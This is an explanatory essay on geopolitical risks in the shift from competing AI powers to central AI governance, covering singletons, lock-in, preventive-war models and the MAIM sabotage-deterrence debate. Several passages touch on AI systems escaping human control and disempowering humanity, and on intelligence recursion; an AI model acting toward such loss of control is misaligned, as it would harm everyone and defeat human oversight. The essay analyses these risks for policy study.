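# Risks of the transition from competing AI powers to central governance of AI

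## What the transition is and why it can be dangerous in itself

Several companies and states now compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and none of them can dictate to the rest. Many proposals would end that competition by putting the most advanced AI under central control, through one government's project, a joint project of several governments, or a treaty with inspections. Moving from competition to central control carries its own risks, apart from the usual question of which is safer. A government that sees central control coming and expects to lose by it may attack a rival, rush a system into use, or hide what it has built, even if the final arrangement would have left everyone better off.

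The transition starts from *multipolar competition*, in which several states or companies develop frontier AI (general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what anyone can build) and none can dictate to the others. *Central governance* is any arrangement that gives one authority, or one jointly enforced set of rules, effective control over that development. *The interval* runs from when actors start to expect central governance until it works and is hard to reverse. The stakes come mostly from *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers expect it to be preceded by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people across intellectual work.

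In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme case a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a universal moral code that people enforced on one another. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Central governance of AI can fall well short of this. For example, two states that inspect each other's data centres still control their own armies and taxes.

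A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The holder could use it to found a singleton, or could hand power back. *Lock-in* means that an arrangement has become very hard to change for a very long time. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) borrows a definition based on uncertainty, in which many long-run outcomes have a real chance before lock-in and far fewer do afterwards. The boundary is vague, because how much uncertainty has to disappear is a matter of judgement.

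The essay also describes how a dominant power could produce lock-in. It would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it command of military and police machines, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. Two rival states could bind themselves to a treaty the same way, so lock-in does not require a singleton.

### What central control could look like

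In a *national project*, a government takes charge of its country's frontier AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an American version. The US government first tightens security at the companies and restricts exports, then becomes heavily involved in development, with the likely aim of building superintelligence. If the project succeeded, the government could shut down competing projects and perhaps force other countries into a regime on American terms.

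A *joint international project* spreads control among several governments. Forethought, a research organisation, cites the precedent of Intelsat, the international body that set up and owned the global satellite communications system. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought tentatively prefers such a project to the alternatives, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. It also concedes that its version is less likely than a UN-led project to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

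A *treaty with verification* leaves states separate and limits what each may do. Verification is how the parties check that others comply, and most proposals start with *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, is less ambitious. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

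The remaining form is *dominance by one power*, which could come about without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides whose instructions the system follows. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, the project soon has superintelligence and, unless others quickly stop it, a decisive strategic advantage that lets it choose what happens to everyone else. The argument depends on how fast, how sustained and how concentrated the acceleration is, and nobody knows these. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can monitor it and intervene.

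Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describe four scenarios that show how these forms relate to the present, and rate each scenario for four dangers. One danger is "loss of control", in which AI systems disempower humanity. Another is "bad lock-in", which covers outcomes such as a stable global tyranny.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
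|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Private companies go on competing with little state control | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | Washington races to superintelligence and global control | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold back each other's AI by threatening to wreck it | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

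The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they openly favour the halt. Someone less worried about loss of control would fill in that column differently. Threat of Sabotage resembles *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It is still multipolar competition, but with enough mutual monitoring it starts to look like a treaty. The joint project has no separate row because Barnett and Scher treat a shared scientific effort as something that might follow a halt.

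They also drew a tree of how one scenario could turn into another. A national project might change course to a halt, for instance, and a treaty might break down into sabotage once one side catches the other cheating. Every branch assumes that the world got through the previous step without catastrophe, so the tree leaves out the failures that make the transition itself dangerous.

### The stages of the interval

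The transition can begin long before anyone signs an agreement, in a stage of *expectation* when governments and companies act on the belief that someone will soon control frontier AI. Forethought warns that the prospect of world government makes excluded countries more likely to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), take short-cuts on safety or launch physical strikes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay defending dispersed power, argues that states that already have weapons able to destroy civilisation may strike first simply because they think a takeover is likely. This would be a *preventive attack*, made because the attacker expects to be in a weaker position later.

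*Bargaining* follows over who decides, what the rules forbid and who gets the benefits. It can break down over a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Scher and colleagues argue that delay is also risky, because the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it becomes that chips spread and monitoring gets harder. A state can also use talks to stall. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how advanced AI might redistribute power, a state close to decisive advantage is discovered, offers token concessions, and uses the extra months to secure that advantage. The essay compares this to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where two years passed between a defector's disclosure and foreign inspections.

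At the *start of controls*, inspectors arrive and the parties begin to give things up while they know least about what the others have hidden. A party to the agreement might attempt a *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance meant to gain a lead before others can respond. The *response window* is the time a state has to detect a breakout and act before it becomes decisive. Detection and response together must take less time than the breakout, a condition that Barnett and Scher state for their sabotage scenario and that also holds for a treaty.

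The next stage is *provisional operation*, when the rules are in effect but the parties could still walk away. Forethought proposes making this stage explicit, with a time limit and a binding promise to renegotiate after a set number of years, like the one Intelsat's members made. It argues that nobody knows how to design a good permanent government for a world with AGI, and that people will do better after more thought. The danger is that the temporary holders of power keep it. The last stage is *entrenchment*, when leaving or changing the arrangement becomes very hard, whether or not it is good.

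These stages can overlap, and a power that wins by force skips the bargaining. A disaster could shorten them all. Chatham House, the London think tank, observes that international regimes have mostly followed failures. Chernobyl led to nuclear safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital rules. Crises make agreement easier to reach because opponents are less able to block it and decisions have to be made quickly, but they also leave less time to work out how inspections would run.

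### Weighing the crossing against staying

Continued competition is also dangerous, because developers who slow down for safety fall behind and dangerous capabilities spread to more actors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on the judgements of 272 experts, gives a 14 to 17% chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and governance failure under business as usual.

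The final regime can go wrong as well. Bostrom points out that when one state among many adopts ruinous policies, rivals overtake it, its people emigrate and better ideas come in from abroad. A singleton with ruinous policies would face none of these corrections.

The dangers of the transition come from the attempt to move from competing AI powers to central governance. A rough test is to imagine two worlds, one in which nobody ever expects central control and one in which it appears overnight in full working order. Harm that would occur in neither world comes from the transition. A missile strike on a data centre to stop a rival from taking control is an example. Haste is harder to classify because companies already race, so only the extra haste counts. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that creating a singleton could be risky in itself, especially if one nation tried it by force while its opponents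 still had significant power. He added that trying to prevent one could be risky too.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that competition carries a 20% risk of catastrophe over the next thirty years, and that central governance, once it works, carries 5%. The destination is four times safer. Now add the risk of getting there. The total is the risk of crossing plus the risk after arrival, where the second part applies only if the world survives the first:

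total risk = crossing risk + (1 − crossing risk) × risk after arrival

If the crossing risk is 10%, the total risk is 14.5%, and the move is worth making. If the crossing risk is 20%, the total risk is 24%, which is worse than staying. The break-even point is a crossing risk of about 16%.

The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that Bostrom appears to have originated. A state risk comes from being in some condition and accumulates for as long as one stays there. A step risk comes from the move to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. If the yearly risks in the example stay constant after arrival and under competition, the picture changes over a century:

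| Choice | Risk over 30 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in competition | 20% | 52% |
| Cross by a route with 10% risk | 14.5% | 24% |
| Cross by a route with 20% risk | 24% | 33% |

Over a hundred years, even the dangerous route to central governance is better than staying in competition. This is a serious argument for accepting some risk in the transition, but not for taking the dangerous route when a safer one is available. It also assumes that the transition succeeds. A failed attempt can return the world to competition, with the harm from the attempt already done. A real transition also takes time, during which the old dangers of competition continue while the new controls are still weak.

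*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try to win control for one nation, and a one-in-four chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe. It gives a one-third chance to an attempt at an outcome in which no nation gains a decisive advantage, and a three-in-four chance that this attempt avoids catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply about a 58% chance of catastrophe. The essay calls the shared outcome "multipolar", but one of its main examples is a single international project under joint inspection, which is central governance. Part of the comparison is therefore between seizing central control and agreeing to it. The numbers are one person's estimates and deserve little weight individually, but the threefold difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe shows how much can depend on the way control comes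 about.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead AI development, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average. The gap may have narrowed for a while in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 12 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though tests chosen by a model's developer are weak evidence. No binding international control of frontier AI exists. *Multipolar Trap*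 (EA Crux Project) notes that the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty, though legally binding, stays within a human rights framework. Chatham House judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both Washington and Beijing at present.

### Whether a sharp transition will happen at all

This picture could be wrong, and governance may instead build up gradually. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a field moving from statements of principle toward rules, evaluations and cooperative arrangements, with high-income countries further along. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists instruments already in force or in preparation, including compute thresholds, mandatory evaluations and incident reporting. If this continues, there may be no single moment when control passes to a central authority, and no obvious deadline by which a rival has to strike. The weakness of this gradual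 path is that governance advances unevenly, so AI development can move to countries with looser rules.

Power may also stay dispersed. Forethought itself includes "not much" among the things that could follow AGI. In that scenario, bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up, and governments adapt without much trouble. Recent evidence gives this some support. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that many specialised systems with different owners could do the work that people expect from one superintelligence.

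Barnett and Scher do not believe the present arrangement can last, because they find it hard to imagine governments leaving AI to private companies if it transforms military power. That seems right, but governments could each take a larger role in AI and remain rivals, with no central authority over them. At the current pace of development, a lead of a few months probably could not become decisive. It might be enough if AI begins to speed up its own development sharply, and nobody can yet rule that out.

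The expectation stage is dangerous even if the expectation is wrong. A government that mistakenly believes its rival is about to take control has the same reasons to hurry, hide or attack as one that is right.

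## Why an expected shift in power can lead to attack

Attack is the most extreme of these reactions and the hardest to explain, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a peaceful deal could leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it and would lose the equivalent of 5 by fighting, so each expects to end up with 45. An equal split would give each 50, and even a 53–47 split would leave both better off than war.

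Fearon gave two main reasons states go to war when they could bargain instead. First, each state knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rivals do and has reason to bluff, so states can misjudge what the other side would accept. Second, even when a good deal exists today, they may be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is called a commitment problem.

AI could make misjudgement more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two rival governments could both expect to win. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

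Better information would help with misjudgement, but not with the commitment problem. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two states can fight even when each knows everything about the other, if power is about to shift far enough and fast enough between them. The rising state would like to make concessions to the declining one to avoid a war, because it only has to get through a short period of weakness. But even if it hands over everything it has now, it cannot guarantee the declining state a share of the future, because by then it will be stronger and nobody can make it keep its word.

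### When attacking pays

A simple model gives the condition for attack. Two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as the yearly gains from territory, trade and influence. The declining state can start a war now, which settles the division for good. War would win it a share p1 of every year's prize, while the damage would cost it c every year. It also cares less about the future than the present, so a gain next year counts for only d times as much as the same gain today, with d below 1. Because 1 + d + d² + … adds up to 1/(1 − d), war now is worth

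(p1 − c)/(1 − d)

If the declining state waits, the most it can hope for this year is the whole prize, 1. By next year power has shifted, and a war would win it only p2. The rising state then has no reason to offer more than p2 − c a year, which is what the declining state could get by fighting. If p2 − c is negative, it offers nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d × max(p2 − c, 0)/(1 − d)

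and the declining state attacks if war is worth more than that:

(p1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d × max(p2 − c, 0)/(1 − d)

The table below uses d = 0.9 and a declining state that would win half the prize by fighting now (p1 = 0.5).

| Situation | p2 | c | War now | Waiting, at best | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.45 | Attack |
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4.6 | Peace |
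| Large shift, costly war | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| Large shift, ruinous war | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

When the shift is large and war does little damage, the rising state could not prevent war even by surrendering everything for a year. The ruinous war is more like one that brings nuclear retaliation, and even a state that expects to lose nearly everything does better by waiting than by starting it. But facing the large shift, the declining state attacks unless its losses from war would exceed 0.4 a year, which is four-fifths of what it would win.

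The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If war would do little damage, a fall within one year from 0.5 to anything below about 0.44 leads to attack. But if a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is spread over seven equal yearly steps, the rising state can compensate its rival at every step, and there is no war. A sudden jump in AI capability is therefore much more dangerous than steady progress to the same point.

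The model leaves a lot out. It treats each government as a single decision-maker that knows its odds of winning, and it assumes that war would stop the shift in power permanently. An attack on data centres that set a rival back by a year would be worth much less, because the attacker would soon face the same choice again.

### How likely an attack over AI is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is a study published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. It sets out a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and considers three scenarios involving AGI. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race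 for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

The inequality suggests one explanation for the finding about monopoly, which may look odd because the state without AGI seems to have more to fear. A state that already has AGI might win 0.9 of the prize by fighting now, but only 0.5 once its rival catches up. Even if war reduces its gains by 0.45 a year, war is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth at most 1.45. It would therefore attack despite losses that deter the weaker state in the table. The rival can offer very little to prevent the attack, because the monopolist can already take nearly everything. Some Americans made a similar case in the 1940s for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, though the United States never did.

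The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the race to AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it. The follower's last good chance to prevent a monopoly comes when the leader is about to achieve AGI. Once the leader has it, the leader may be tempted to strike instead. CNAS adds that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

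That blurring probably makes a deliberate attack less likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND author, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. It also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This seems the best reason to accept RAND's low estimate. Any attack a government could risk would probably not stop the rival for long, because an attack that might do so would invite nuclear retaliation.

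In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also give rivals a reason to attack. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. To be decisive, it would have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If these assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might rationally attack its data centres and chip factories before it was finished. They could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that the war would stay limited. They would only need to destroy enough of the programme to remove the American lead.

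This conflicts less with the RAND study than it first appears to. Katzke and Futerman describe what follows if superintelligence is decisive and governments believe that it is, but they do not argue that either is true. Rejecting these assumptions leaves less reason to fear an attack, but it also removes the main argument for racing.

Their extension of the argument from full war to limited war is open to doubt, because the attacker would have to trust a nuclear-armed state to accept the loss of its most important technology without escalating. A government might still take that risk if it thought the alternative was permanent subjection. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war.

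War games give some hints about how people reason in this position. Katzke and Futerman cite a game about AI competition, published by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2024, in which the runners-up regularly went to war. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise on an AI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who saw an advantage in moving first wanted a more aggressive response. Players lose nothing real when they start a war in a game, so these results are weak evidence of how often governments would start one. But they suggest that a person's view of the technology strongly affects how much risk seems reasonable.

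### Disbelief as a brake on war

Many leaders may not yet believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, since they have no concrete evidence of it and no experience dealing with it. A government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like a harmless computing project. But the same complacency makes governments underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

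The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. It interprets the RAND study to mean that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world may therefore make war more likely, but keeping them ignorant would leave them unprepared. Import AI says that most people would choose to inform leaders, but it treats the question as unresolved.

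Suppose that leaders see some chance of the large shift in the table, and expect no change otherwise. If the cost of war is low, they attack once they put that chance above about 15%. If the cost is 0.3 a year, the threshold is about 44%. So when the cost of war is low, leaders can be quite sceptical about superintelligence and still have reason to attack. Scepticism does much more to prevent an attack when the cost is high.

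It is hard to tell how much of this disbelief is left. In 2024, a commission of the US Congress recommended a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Donald Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but he could say this without believing in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has also repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. It probably would not have done so if it thought those chips would decide who ruled the world. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues worry that it may start trying if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

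Rendall and colleagues think that states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI in a rapidly accelerating cycle. Such a visible breakthrough could quickly convince the state that was behind that power was about to shift, while leaving it little time to act.

### Would AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

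A state that can destroy its enemy's cities in retaliation has some protection even from a much stronger rival. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which analysts fear AI could remove that protection. For example, AI could find missile submarines and mobile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them before they could be used, or it could help build a missile defence that stops every incoming missile.

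Fearon himself is sceptical. Rendall and colleagues report that, in his chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countermeasures could thwart these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. They also cite him for the point that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. If he is right, the shift in power would be smaller and slower than the people who fear it expect. A follower that kept its deterrent would lose influence and wealth but could still prevent its own conquest.

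Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that we cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People before modern medicine could hardly imagine viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They also argue that false fears about a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. This second reply seems more important here, because even if the weaker side's missiles will still work in ten years, deterrence cannot prevent a preventive attack unless that side's leaders believe they will.

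A frightened state might also automate its nuclear forces instead of attacking. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to automate launch decisions, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. This could preserve deterrence, but it would give people less chance to catch a mistake. More generally, a race would speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, so the expected shift in power could lead to a war that neither government had chosen.

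Espionage might make the shift in power less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in an earlier paper, *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), that it could make any advantage short-lived. A follower that expects to catch up through espionage has little reason to attack. But a leader that expects espionage will tighten security, and then the follower can no longer count on catching up this way.

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. It would be enough for both sides to think that losing access to the chips would leave them permanently behind, even if neither believed in superintelligence or decided to bomb data centres in the other's homeland. An estimate that covers only deliberate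 attacks on AI projects would leave out this risk.

### When a move to central control is the trigger

A trailing state in an open race has some hope of catching up, but central control can take that hope away. A state that expects to be shut out of the new arrangement expects its bargaining power to fall soon and stay low, which corresponds to a low p2 in the inequality. If the other side has announced a national project or a date for signing a treaty, the excluded state may also have a rough deadline for acting.

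Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a plan of this kind in June 2024. The United States would race to stay ahead, use part of its lead to make its AI safe, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war in the meantime. He also seemed to assume that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. A promise of generous terms would face the commitment problem, since China could not enforce it afterwards.

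Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to pursue superintelligence without a significant risk of war with another great power, and all three are unattractive. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but electricity use, supply chains and the activity of researchers would probably reveal it. Third, China might think its own chances of winning were good enough not to risk an attack, but that would require a very close race, which would leave no time for safety.

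When a government takes over its country's AI companies, it weakens the reasons a rival might have not to attack. The takeover shows rivals that the government takes superintelligence seriously, and it is hard to hide. If the government also pools the companies' chips and researchers, a rival that is behind has less reason to think it can still win.

Strict security can also increase the risk of attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that stealing from a project helps rivals keep up, so they may attack it if security prevents theft. Such security also tends to require extreme centralisation, which makes the project more vulnerable to a single military strike. The usual objection that there are too many targets would then be weaker. A national project could therefore make war more attractive both by increasing the harm that a rival expects from waiting and by improving the chance that an attack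 works.

Other forms of central control would affect outsiders differently. If several countries kept building AI in a joint project without China, Beijing might see it as much like an American project with more members. A treaty that stops everyone is less threatening. If Russia stayed outside the American- and Chinese-led treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, it would come under pressure not to build frontier AI. But the treaty would also stop the two states most likely to dominate frontier AI, and Russia might reasonably prefer that to one of them winning. This fits Barnett and Scher's judgement that a halt carries a low risk of war and a national project a high one. But a halt reassures outsiders only if they believe that its members are not secretly continuing to build AI.

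One remedy is to give the follower a share in the arrangement that it expects to keep. In the example where war does little damage, the follower would have to expect at least 0.44 of the prize after the shift, compared with the 0.5 it could win by fighting now. That is a lot to concede for a leader that expects to win everything soon.

Another remedy is to make falling behind less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States build up its resilience and its ability to counter new AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which country leads in AI. A state that can withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand. But rivals might not welcome all of these measures, because better US defences against their weapons could weaken their deterrents.

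Katzke and Futerman think that the danger of war can persuade states to hold back. In their example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers equally bad. Leaving aside the risk of war, a government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if going ahead also carried more than about an 11% risk that China would attack first, starting an equally disastrous war, the total risk would pass 20% and restraint would be the better choice.

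They model the result as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries.

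The conclusion depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. If the lone racer got 8 instead of 2, holding back would make sense only if there were at least a one-in-three chance that the rival would too. Above 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. Threats of sabotage are meant to lower the value of racing alone, and promises of restraint are meant to make losing less frightening. A leader convinced that his country can win safely and that the rival will not dare to attack would race even if he were certain that the other side had stopped.

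## Two proposals for keeping rivals from fighting

The leading AI power will race if it feels sure of winning, and a follower that feels sure of losing may attack. Two proposals are meant to change these incentives before any central authority exists. In the first, each state threatens to wreck a rival's bid for dominance so that the bid no longer looks worthwhile. In the second, the leader promises not to use its lead to crush anyone and tries to make that promise believable.

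### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, named the first proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Most of the later debate about AI and deterrence responds to the paper.

A state that races to build superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to stop it, because it might lose control of the system and endanger every other state, or keep control and gain power over them all. Hendrycks and colleagues think that stopping it would be fairly easy, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to protect. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage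 the site during construction. A state that understands this will expect its bid for a monopoly to fail, and so won't make one.

They present MAIM partly as a description of the present. In the abstract they write that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, though in an appendix they say only that it "may soon exist". The more cautious claim fits the evidence better. They say MAIM works once states collectively recognise the situation they are in. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, concede that few people so far see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. States have a real incentive to sabotage, but they don't always act on such incentives. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and then let China build the bomb.

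Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and then moves up to covert sabotage of a rival's project. The next rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then physical strikes, which they think would probably be unnecessary. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

An arrangement like this could easily slide into war, so the paper recommends measures to steady it. Governments should tell each other what the steps of escalation are, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something bigger. They should develop better means of cyber sabotage, so that they are less tempted to use missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. They should also stop chips from being smuggled to extremists and rogue regimes, which are hard to deter. Inspections would help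 governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree not to protect their AI projects too well. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation.

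Under nuclear deterrence, a state holds back because its victim could still retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it holds back because rivals could sabotage its AI project pre-emptively. Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful, which depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also use this difference to answer *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that victims could identify a saboteur or that states could retaliate reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state can fear losing its project without knowing who would wreck it.

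This makes timing important. Unlike a nuclear power, which can wait until someone attacks it, a state that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds. If it acts too early, it may start an unnecessary war.

### Knowing when to act

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes the difficulties of monitoring a rival's AI progress. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much and are much harder to see. Senior officials in Washington said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built for considerably less than American frontier models. Progress may also come in bursts that are over before analysts understand them. At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, some across several sites, so a foreign intelligence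 service has a lot to watch. Spying can also cause a crisis, because the state being spied on can't easily tell monitoring from theft.

Governments might miss a rival's breakthrough until the rival is already dominant, or believe there has been a breakthrough when there hasn't. In Arnold's example, the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and activates its sabotage plans, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

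False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. With these invented numbers, about two-thirds of alarms would be false, because real breakthroughs are rare. A frightened government might still act on a one-in-three chance of permanent subjection. Arnold adds that each side may expect the other to attack on mere suspicion, which gives both a reason to attack first.

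Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since poor intelligence about rivals is dangerous in any race, and the transparency they recommend would help. But a misreading does more damage when a government's official doctrine is to act on signs of progress than when it is to wait.

A clear red line would reduce the guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing it at the start of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that even this line is fuzzy. AI can take over research gradually, and the United States could also expand its computing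 capacity and training runs in small increments, so that China never sees an obvious moment to step in.

David Abecassis of MIRI worries instead that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years, and that if those projections turn out wrong, inspections would allow red lines to be set earlier, with more margin. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a recursion that squeezes ten years of progress into one. That would probably leave enough time for a cyberattack, but very little for working out with the other government whether one was justified.

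They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example: Russia doesn't know what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never responded.

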